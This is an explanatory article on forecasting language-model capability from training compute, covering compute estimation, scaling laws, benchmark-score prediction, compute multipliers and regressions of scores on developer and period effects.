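# Forecasting AI capability from training compute, and why developers differ at equal compute

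## What it takes to forecast capability from compute

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on text. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the network predicts text well. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Models with more training compute have mostly been more capable, consistently enough that forecasters use compute to estimate what future models will be able to do. But developers who use the same amount of compute can produce models that clearly differ in capability.

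A compute-based forecast has three steps. The forecaster projects how much compute developers will put into training by some date, converts that amount into a level of capability with a curve fitted to existing models, and then allows for scatter, the spread of capability among models with equal training compute. All three steps depend on knowing how much compute past models used, which developers often don't publish.

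### Counting the operations

Analysts usually estimate training compute, C, from the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run, D. The standard approximation is C = 6ND. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain where the six comes from in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the network multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. This takes about four more operations per parameter, bringing the total to six.

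*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports everything the formula needs to estimate the training compute of Meta's Llama 2 70B. The model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so C = 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The paper also reports that training used 1,720,320 hours of Nvidia A100 chip time, which can be used to check the estimate. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the chips could have done at most about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The formula's estimate is 43% of that maximum, which is consistent with the 30 to 50% that large training runs typically reach, according to *Estimation*, a methods guide from the research institute Epoch AI.

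The formula is an approximation. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any given token, N has to count only the active ones. Researchers have also counted N differently for ordinary models. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, while later work included them. With these inputs, 6ND covers only pretraining, the long first phase on a large corpus that produces a base model. It leaves out the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that come afterwards (post-training) and the computation a model uses when it answers (inference compute).

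Secrecy is a bigger problem than any of these. Epoch AI's 90% confidence ranges span a factor of 3 either way when it has good information, 10 when it has to make assumptions, and 31 when it is mostly guessing. It estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and labels the figure speculative. For some closed models it infers compute from benchmark scores, so anyone studying how scores depend on compute has to exclude those estimates to avoid circular reasoning.

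### How fast training compute has grown

With those estimates, the first step of a forecast is fairly simple. Epoch AI found that the compute of the largest models grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year in data up to May 2024. Its *Trends in AI*, as updated on November 5, 2026, gives the latest figure, a factor of 5 a year for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, compute grows by an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) in about 17 months.

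Faster chips, more chips and longer runs drive the growth. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each using 63 frontier models released since 2018. The number of chips per run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of a run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Multiplied together, these give about 3.6, which is less than the 4.2 measured directly from the same models' total compute, because developers don't disclose all three quantities for every model. Among the models with complete records, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth and longer runs for about a third. Epoch AI expects runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027.

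Epoch AI checked the extrapolation by starting from OpenAI's GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and applying growth of 4 times a year. That gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4 × 10²⁵ for December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra did. Epoch's estimates for the two models are close to these, at 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. But the check is weaker than it looks because the growth rate came from data that included both models. Data up to June 2020 alone gave growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models in general and 6.9 times for frontier models. Those rates put GPT-4 between roughly 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost a tenfold range after less than three years.

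Forecasters can also project compute from the factors that determine it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) combines the money invested in the largest training cluster, the computing power a dollar buys, and the length of the training run. In its median scenario, compute grows by a factor of 4.6 a year and the largest cluster costs $200 billion in 2030. That cluster costs $30 billion in the conservative scenario and $1 trillion in the aggressive one, so investment alone leaves a 33-fold uncertainty over five years.

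### From compute to loss, and from loss to scores

The second step needs a measure of capability, and the one closest to the training process is loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, averaged over text it was not trained on. Lower loss is better. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

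Loss falls with compute along a smooth curve, a scaling law. (The term also covers curves in parameters or data, and curves for other measures of performance.) Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of about 0.05, which means that ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. A pure power law heads towards zero, and loss can't get there, because no model could predict human text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore added a floor. From more than 400 training runs they fitted

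L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the irreducible loss, the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters and the third the penalty for finite data. A developer with a fixed budget C = 6ND wants the split between N and D that makes L smallest. At that split both penalties shrink as the same power of C, with exponent b = αβ/(α + β), and the formula simplifies to

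L = E + aC^(−b)

A curve that fits past training runs well can still predict larger ones poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Hoffmann formula on the original data and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widened.

Most people care more about what a model can do than about its loss. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers. Benchmark scores behave differently from loss because they have a minimum and a maximum. A weak model guesses. As models improve, they get the easier questions right, then most of the others, until only a few hard or faulty ones remain. The score therefore follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. A straight line fitted to the middle of that curve eventually predicts scores above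 100%, so analysts often convert the score s to its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), which turns the standard S-curve into a straight line.

The four Llama 2 models show the difference. They are a model family, which means that one developer trained models of different sizes with broadly the same recipe. Each was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The scores below are for the base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects.

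| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 8.4 × 10²² | 45.3% | −0.19 |
| 13 billion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 54.8% | 0.19 |
| 34 billion | 4.1 × 10²³ | 62.6% | 0.52 |
| 70 billion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 68.9% | 0.80 |

From the smallest model to the largest, compute rises tenfold, the score rises 23.6 points and the logit rises 0.98. If the score rose another 23.6 points with each further tenfold increase in compute, it would reach 92.5% and then an impossible 116%. If the logit rose another 0.98 each time instead, the score would reach about 86% and then 94%. Four points are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and these don't lie exactly on a straight line even in logits, because the first step is steeper than the other two. Guessing among four answer options gives an average score of 25%, so a careful fit would also set the bottom of the S-curve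 at 25% instead of zero.

The logit also matches an intuition about progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, remark that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Both are gains of five points, but in logits the first is a gain of 6.3 and the second a gain of 0.7.

A single benchmark stops being informative once models score near its maximum. One remedy is a capability index, a single number estimated from a model's scores on many benchmarks. Another is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human.

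### Effective compute

Models improved between 2020 and 2026 through more compute, but also through better methods and data. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, expressed such improvements in units of compute. They measured how much compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. By 2019, this took 44 times less compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the efficiency gain was 25-fold, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. They multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective compute", meaning the compute that someone would have needed to reach the 2018 results by scaling up 2012 models, with more parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that."

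Effective compute is C_eff = M × C, where C is training compute and M is the compute multiplier. M measures how much more each unit of training compute counts for with a given method, date or developer. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, a better method shifts the whole curve left by log M, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains.

M is measured relative to a reference method, so a value of M is meaningless unless that method is specified. Even small choices about the reference matter. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if AlexNet's creators had stopped training after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, when it had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold.

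The level of compute can matter more. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases, so the gap widens with scale, and the paper therefore treats the multiplier as a function of compute. If a developer trains the same Transformer recipe every year on a bigger budget, the developer's M grows each year when measured against an LSTM but stays at 1 when measured against the first of those Transformers.

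### How a multiplier can pass for compute

Differences in M are one way to describe the scatter in the third step. The developer effect is the part of the scatter that all of one developer's models share, but M can also vary within a company. DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla with the same compute, but Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher. On the Llama 2 slope of about one logit per factor of ten, that gain is equivalent to roughly doubling compute. An example between companies comes from Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which reports that Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI found its very large GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

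For example, suppose two hypothetical models, Alder and Birch, are tested on a benchmark where the logit is 0 at 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute and rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in effective compute. Alder's developer uses the reference method, so M = 1, while Birch's developer has M = 10.

If Alder trains on 10²⁵ FLOP and Birch on 10²⁴, both have an effective compute of 10²⁵ and both score 73%. Birch's higher M offsets its lower training compute, so an analyst who plots score against training compute sees a flat line and might wrongly conclude that ten times the compute doesn't improve the score.

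If both models are trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, Alder still scores 73%, but Birch scores 88%, which Alder's method would reach with 10²⁶ FLOP. If Birch's developer keeps its compute secret, an analyst who infers it from the score using Alder's method will overestimate it tenfold. Epoch AI runs into this problem when it infers compute from benchmarks, and suggests fitting only models with similar algorithmic efficiency.

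The most misleading case, I'd argue nobody would notice from the plot alone.

An analyst can overestimate the effect of compute when the developer with the bigger compute budget also has the better methods. Suppose Alder trains a model on 10²⁴ FLOP that scores 50%, and Birch trains one on 10²⁵ FLOP that scores 88%. The logit rises by 2 with a tenfold increase in compute. Half of that rise comes from Birch's better methods, but the analyst attributes all of it to compute. The analyst therefore predicts that a successor to Birch's model, trained on 10²⁶ FLOP with the same methods, will score 98%. It actually scores 95%, so it gets more than twice as many answers wrong as predicted.

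Training compute grows fivefold each year, so a tenfold error in M also shifts the date a capability is forecast to arrive by about 17 months.

Separating M from C requires a family of models from each developer, not just one model. If M stays constant within a family, the slope across its sizes reflects compute alone, and the horizontal distance between two families' curves is the difference in log M. Shifting each family by its own log M should then collapse all the points onto one curve, but only if the families' curves have the same shape. If one curve is steeper than another, as with the Transformer and the LSTM, no single value of M will line them up.

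## Scaling experiments within one training recipe

When a team trains all its models with one recipe (the same data, architecture and code), M stays constant, only scale varies, and the team knows exactly how much compute each run used. Forecasting from compute should therefore work best in this setting, and differences between developers can't explain any remaining errors.

### Forecasting loss

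Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on web text. They varied parameters, data and compute separately and found that loss followed a power law in each, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Width and depth hardly mattered as long as the total number of parameters stayed the same. In their fit, the best number of parameters for a given amount of compute C grew as C^0.73, so with ten times the compute a developer should train a model about five times as large on a little less than twice as much text.

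Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind ran the same kind of experiment with models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and got a different answer. They estimated the best model size in three ways. They trained each size of model for several lengths of time and recorded the lowest loss any model reached at each level of compute. They also trained models of different sizes with the same compute and looked for the size with the lowest loss. Finally, they fitted their loss formula to all the runs. With all three methods, they found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute should go into a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as much text. In the published fit, the exponents α and β are 0.34 and 0.28, which makes b about 0.15. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 30% of the loss above the floor.

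Both teams had smooth curves that fitted their own runs, but a developer who followed the earlier advice would have trained models that were too large on too little text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* traces much of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues leaving out embedding parameters. This hardly matters for large models, but embeddings make up a large share of a small model, so omitting them changed the exponent. Later work has supported Hoffmann's result. Meta repeated Hoffmann's second method when it planned its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the best number of tokens grew as C^0.53. The loss also became less sensitive to model size at larger compute budgets, so choosing a slightly wrong size raises it only a little.

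OpenAI used the same kind of curve to forecast a flagship model in advance. As OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains, the company fitted a power law with a floor to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and extrapolated to GPT-4's final loss. It made the forecast shortly after the run began and used no partial results. To measure loss it used its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. On the published graph GPT-4 lies on the curve, but OpenAI gave no numerical error and hid the amount of compute by setting GPT-4's to 1. (It released more loss figures in 2026.)

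The company also forecast a skill, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. HumanEval is a set of short Python programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the probability that one attempt solves it. OpenAI found that the mean logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law:

−mean(ln pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Very low pass rates are hard to measure, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

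This was a weaker test than a forecast of the benchmark score. If a model always solves one problem and solves another in 1% of attempts, its average pass rate is about 50%, but the pass rate that corresponds to the mean logarithm is 10%. GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval, and the technical report contains no advance prediction of that number. The forecast also omitted the problems where a new ability would have shown up. Another task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds and ignore how it turned out. Performance on this task had fallen with scale among OpenAI's smaller models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so an extrapolation from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

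### Why a score is harder to predict than a loss

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measures how much each step in turning a model's loss into a multiple-choice score weakens the correlation with training compute. The researchers used five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. For each question, they calculated the correlation between models' results and their training compute within each family.

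Calculating a score starts with the probability the model gives the right answer, out of everything it could write next. The negative logarithm of that probability is the model's loss on that question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, this loss tracked compute well, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions.

The next step compares the right answer with the wrong ones by dividing its probability by the total probability of all the listed options. After this step, only 40% of questions still had a correlation above 0.75. The last step gives a score of 1 if the right answer has the highest probability of the listed options and 0 otherwise, and the correlations dropped again.

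A made-up question shows how a model can improve on the first measure and fail on the last.

| Option | Smaller model: probability | Smaller model: share | Larger model: probability | Larger model: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.020 | 50% | 0.040 | 40% |
| Wrong answer 1 | 0.010 | 25% | 0.050 | 50% |
| Wrong answer 2 | 0.005 | 12.5% | 0.005 | 5% |
| Wrong answer 3 | 0.005 | 12.5% | 0.005 | 5% |
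| Mark | 1 | | 0 | |

The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability, so its loss on the question falls from 3.9 to 3.2. But it also gives one of the wrong answers five times the probability, so its score drops from 1 to 0. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, perhaps because larger models are better at recognising what an answer to the question would look like. The relation is loose, since the probability of the wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude among questions where the right answer had the same probability.

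These fluctuations don't simply cancel out over a whole benchmark. When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the mark changes only if one of them was close to beating the right answer, so the average probability on wrong answers is a poor predictor of the average mark. Replacing the mark with the Brier score, a continuous measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the ideal, didn't restore the correlations, because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

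The drop at the last step is partly an artefact of marking each answer as simply right or wrong. Suppose every model below a certain size gets a question wrong and every larger one gets it right. Compute then predicts the result perfectly, but its rank correlation with the result can't exceed 0.87, and is below 0.75 if the switch comes near either end of the range. This doesn't explain the earlier fall from 90% to 40%, because both of those measures are continuous.

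Problems that ask a model to write out a solution have no listed wrong answers, which may have helped OpenAI's coding forecast. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested such problems with Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers fitted a power law with a floor to the pass rates of models trained with less compute on grade-school maths problems, then used it to predict the pass rate of the model trained with the most, about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The forecast and the fitted parameters were unreliable unless the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. With those models included, the error in the negative log pass rate levelled off at about 10%.

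Frontier training compute currently grows by two orders of magnitude in a little under three years. OpenAI's coding forecast covered three orders of magnitude. The Pythia experiment probably understates how well a careful developer can forecast, because it used only 128 problems per benchmark and many of its data points were snapshots from unfinished runs.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues fitted a second curve that replaced compute with the probability a model gives to a correct worked solution. Its parameters stayed stable over about five orders of magnitude of compute, a much wider range than for the first curve. But its forecasts were no more accurate overall, and to use it before training, a forecaster must first predict that probability from compute.

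### Two-step prediction

Several teams fit one curve from compute to task loss, which is the negative log-probability of the right answers on a benchmark, and a second curve, usually S-shaped, from task loss to accuracy. Task loss changes smoothly with compute. The second curve doesn't involve compute, so they can fit it using data from any trained model.

In a model ladder, the data points come from a series of small models that a team trains in order to predict larger ones. One team used models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters to predict the accuracy of two models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training the ladder took 1% of the two larger models' combined compute. The predictions were within two points of the true accuracy on four of the eight benchmarks, with larger errors on the other four.

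Meta extrapolated much further for Llama 3. It trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets of up to 10²² FLOP, and fitted the first curve to the best model at each budget. The second curve relates task loss to accuracy, and for this one Meta added the Llama 2 models, which had used far more compute and so reached higher accuracy. Those models had a different data mix and tokenizer, so Meta was assuming that the relation holds across recipes. Llama 3 405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times the largest run in the first fit. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the forecast only slightly underestimated the model's accuracy. The paper gives this result for only one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, and doesn't give a numerical error, so it is hard to tell how much luck was involved.

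Each step adds its own error. An S-curve is steepest in the middle, where a small mistake in the predicted task loss becomes a large mistake in the score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that forecasters should skip the intermediate step. Their formula, from research at Apple, goes straight from compute to accuracy:

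−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0. OpenAI used the same form for pass rates. If α were 0.2, a model with a Q of 50% would reach 65% with ten times the compute and 76% with a hundred times.

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted each method to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% for the two-step method with an S-curve and 6.7% with a straight line. The 2.0% may understate the direct formula's error, since its listed errors on twelve separate benchmarks average 4.7%, with 13.4% on the worst, a coding test. A factor of 6.7 is also a short extrapolation, equal to about 14 months of growth in frontier compute. Nobody has published the same comparison for an extrapolation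 as long as Llama 3's, where compounding errors would matter most.

The direct formula also has limits within its range. On each benchmark, models below a certain level of compute score too close to chance for a reliable fit. A scaling curve for a skill also applies only to the data mix the models were trained on. When the team trained a second series on C4, a corpus of ordinary web text, instead of a mix that included code and maths, the formula still worked for general knowledge, but scores on code and maths stayed at chance.

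### How often the trends hold

Developers choose which forecasts to publish, so successful ones are probably overrepresented. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined a broader set of 46 tasks, using results that Gadre and colleagues released in 2024. They checked whether scores followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. Scores did so on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

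The 39% reflects a fairly strict test. Tasks in the last group follow the usual S-curve, which a forecaster can fit once some models have passed the bend. Before that point, results from small models are of little use for predicting how larger ones will perform. The figure also counts each task separately. Gadre and colleagues had found a much clearer trend in the average over many tasks, so general ability is easier to forecast than a particular skill.

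Seemingly harmless changes, such as measuring loss on different text, can alter the trend between loss and test performance. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text corpus. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, both groups followed the same trend when the team measured loss on C4. When the team measured loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed to perform much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a question-answering test, the same switch reversed which corpus looked better.

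Details of the test also matter. Ten of the tasks appear in a 2025 dataset by Magnusson and colleagues, which uses different prompts and model designs and sometimes a different number of answer options. On CommonsenseQA, the score rose and fell as scale increased in the older data but improved smoothly in the newer data. BoolQ showed no trend in the newer data because the models' losses were too similar for one to be visible.

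According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same data are about equally capable when their pretraining loss is equal, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. This result is more encouraging than the irregular trends but compatible with them, because models trained on one corpus can share a single curve from loss to score even if that curve is bent or flat for a particular task. But if the curve depends on the data, developers with different corpora could reach equal loss without equal capability.

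Predictions of loss are sensitive to the choice of fitting method. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares the Hoffmann formula with a Kaplan-style power law under controlled conditions. It uses a separate statistical model, trained on 4,524 checkpoints from about 1,000 language model training runs, to estimate the loss of any other run within seconds. It also includes a similar system for models that match images with text. In the language model tests, each method could use runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and had to predict the lowest loss at 20 times that budget.

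No combination of fitting method and strategy for choosing runs was best everywhere. The Hoffmann formula usually predicted loss better than a plain power law, but the power law did better on language models when an adaptive search had chosen the runs. The power law was more robust for predicting the best model size, provided the runs covered the range of sizes systematically. The Hoffmann formula has five adjustable parameters, and very different values can fit the same losses almost equally well while implying quite different best model sizes. On the image-text models, the formula failed to predict the best size, because C = 6ND doesn't hold for them.

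These experiments were all small. The largest language-model runs in *ScAn-Bench* used 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train Llama 3. The comparison also relies on estimated losses, and errors in them could favour one method over another. Still, two analysts with the same budget for experiments can reach different forecasts, even at a factor of 20 and with a fixed recipe.

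### When training curves coincide

The most precise regularity within one recipe is that loss curves for models of different sizes, recorded over the whole of training, collapse onto a single curve when both axes are rescaled. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found this in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, where they trained each model for the length of run that makes best use of its compute. They divided the compute used so far by the run's total, so that every run goes from 0 to 1. They also subtracted the irreducible loss E and divided the remainder by its value at the end of the run, so that every curve finishes at 1.

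The Hoffmann formula explains why. Consider a model with N parameters that has seen a fraction x of its D training tokens. Its loss above the floor is A/N^α + B/(xD)^β. At the best split between parameters and data, the two penalties at the end of training stand in a fixed ratio: B/D^β equals r times A/N^α, where r = α/β. Dividing the loss above the floor by its final value gives

(r·x^(−β) + 1)/(r + 1)

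The formula no longer contains N or D, so the curve is the same for every model size. With Hoffmann's published exponents, any model's loss above the floor is 12% higher halfway through training than at the end. The derivation applies to a constant learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters). Other schedules change the shape of the curve, but Qiu and colleagues found that the change is nearly the same for every size.

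To judge how closely the curves agreed, the team compared their spread with the noise between repeated runs of a single model that differed only in their random starting conditions. With a constant learning rate, the spread and the noise were about equal. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the rescaled curves for models of different sizes differed by less than the noise, in some cases throughout the second half of training. This is partly because of the rescaling itself. A run whose loss is slightly high by chance midway usually still has a high loss at the end, so dividing by its own final loss cancels much of the chance variation.

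The collapse is useful for checking a recipe. In one test, the team gave every model the same learning rate instead of adjusting it to model size. The smaller models' final losses were almost identical to those under the correct settings, but the rescaled curves no longer matched. A developer could notice such a mistake in small runs, before training larger models. The same precision may not hold for frontier models. The Transformers in these experiments had only 10 to 80 million parameters and trained on small generated images and records of chess games, and the remaining models were simpler networks trained on synthetic data.

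The collapse also does not yet explain why developers differ. Suppose Birch's developer needs a tenth of the compute that Alder's developer needs to reach any loss. If each trains a series of models and rescales the curves as Qiu and colleagues did, every curve in both series ends at 1 on both axes, so the graph no longer shows the tenfold advantage. E is also fitted separately for each series, which removes any difference in the floor.

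## Regressions across public models from many developers

Most forecasters can't run scaling experiments with a developer's own recipe, so they collect benchmark scores and compute estimates for published models and fit one curve to all of them. In such data, compute varies along with everything else that differs between developers, so the curve is less accurate than one fitted within a single recipe, and its slope is harder to interpret.

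### One curve through many models

David Owen of Epoch AI ran an early test of this approach in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024). Owen pooled models with eleven architectures, covering five orders of magnitude of compute, and extrapolated their scores across one more order of magnitude of compute. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks, the forecast of the average score was off by about 6 percentage points. Forecasts for single tasks were off by about 18 points, a larger error because averaging partly cancels out the errors on separate tasks.

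Epoch AI now uses S-curves like Owen's in reverse to estimate the training compute of models whose developers keep it secret. It tested the method on a handful of models with known compute, leaving each out of the fit in turn, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest listed error was for DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train but was estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴. Epoch had limited the fit to models at least as efficient as Llama 3. Choosing similar models removes much of the scatter, so errors across all public models would be larger.

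Epoch also published plots of scores against compute for two harder tests. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems from a collection of competition mathematics. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) reports that most models below 10²⁴ FLOP did no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, and some did worse because they misunderstood the question format. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, scores rose by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, or about 8 points a year if compute grows fivefold a year. Scores on MATH Level 5 rose faster, by 17 points per tenfold increase, but the trend was much noisier.

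Newer models in these plots, such as Microsoft's Phi-4, did better than older ones with the same compute, so the slopes mix the effect of compute with the effect of release date. The plots also leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch had no compute estimates for them.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how much a good developer could achieve with a given amount of compute, which a curve through the average doesn't show. They used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ran the same tests on open-weight models until March 2025. They also tested over 2,000 more themselves, some released as late as March 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve of score against pretraining compute, set so that 98% of models with a given compute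 should score below it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve is at 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA.

They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next three months. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On MATH Level 5, more new models than expected scored above the curve in the earliest comparison, so developers were getting more mathematical ability from the same compute.

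This is a lenient test, because a line at 100% would be above every model and still miss the target by only two points. Zhang and colleagues also report the pinball loss, a stricter measure that penalises a curve for being too high as well as too low. On new models, the S-curve's pinball loss was 21% lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute. Compute helped, but a forecaster who knew only the best recent scores would have done fairly well. The test also covered only the range of compute that both periods shared, so it didn't test extrapolation to larger models.

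### Separating compute from date and developer

A single pooled curve can't distinguish a developer that uses more compute from one that uses it better. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. The MIT researchers collected MMLU-Pro scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and fitted the regression

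ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score, rescaled so that guessing gives 0, and C is training compute. The slope β is the number of logits gained with each tenfold increase in compute. The period effect δ raises or lowers the scores of all models from the same period together, so it captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer effect ν does the same for all models from one developer. The residual ε is the remainder for each individual model.

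Mertens and colleagues divided the data into three periods and measured δ relative to the first, which ended in September 2023. They estimated ν separately for ten major developers, relative to a group of small ones. The estimated slope was 0.789, so a model that scores 50% would reach 69% with ten times the compute if its developer and period stayed the same.

The regression also gives compute multipliers. Multiplying compute by M adds β log₁₀M to the right-hand side. An effect of size δ is therefore equivalent to a multiplier that satisfies β log₁₀M = δ, which gives

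M = 10^(δ/β)

The effect for the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5, so a developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match the score of a typical model from the last period. The same calculation for Microsoft's effect of 1.407 gives 10^1.783, or about 61.

| Developer | Effect (logits) | Standard error | Compute multiplier |
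|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 62 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 61 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

Models from the same developer also differ a lot. After allowing for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a major developer's model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th percentile. With a slope of 0.789 logits per tenfold increase in compute, a factor of 41 corresponds to 1.27 logits, about the difference between scoring 30% and 60%.

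This spread shows roughly how accurate the regression is for a single model. If the residuals follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.5 logits. When the regression predicts a score of 50%, one model in five will then score below 35% or above 65%, even though the forecaster knows the developer, period and compute. Of two models from the same developer and period, the one with ten times the compute will score higher about 87% of the time. With three times the compute, that falls to about 70%.

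Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to compare the factors across the whole sample. Adding a factor to a regression increases the share of the variation that the regression explains, but the size of the increase depends on which factors are already included. Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation, developer alone explains 30%, and together they explain 50%. Compute adds 40 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, so its Shapley share is the average, 30%. The developer's share is 20%. When developers with more compute also have better methods, the decomposition splits the overlap evenly between compute and developer, whatever the real cause.

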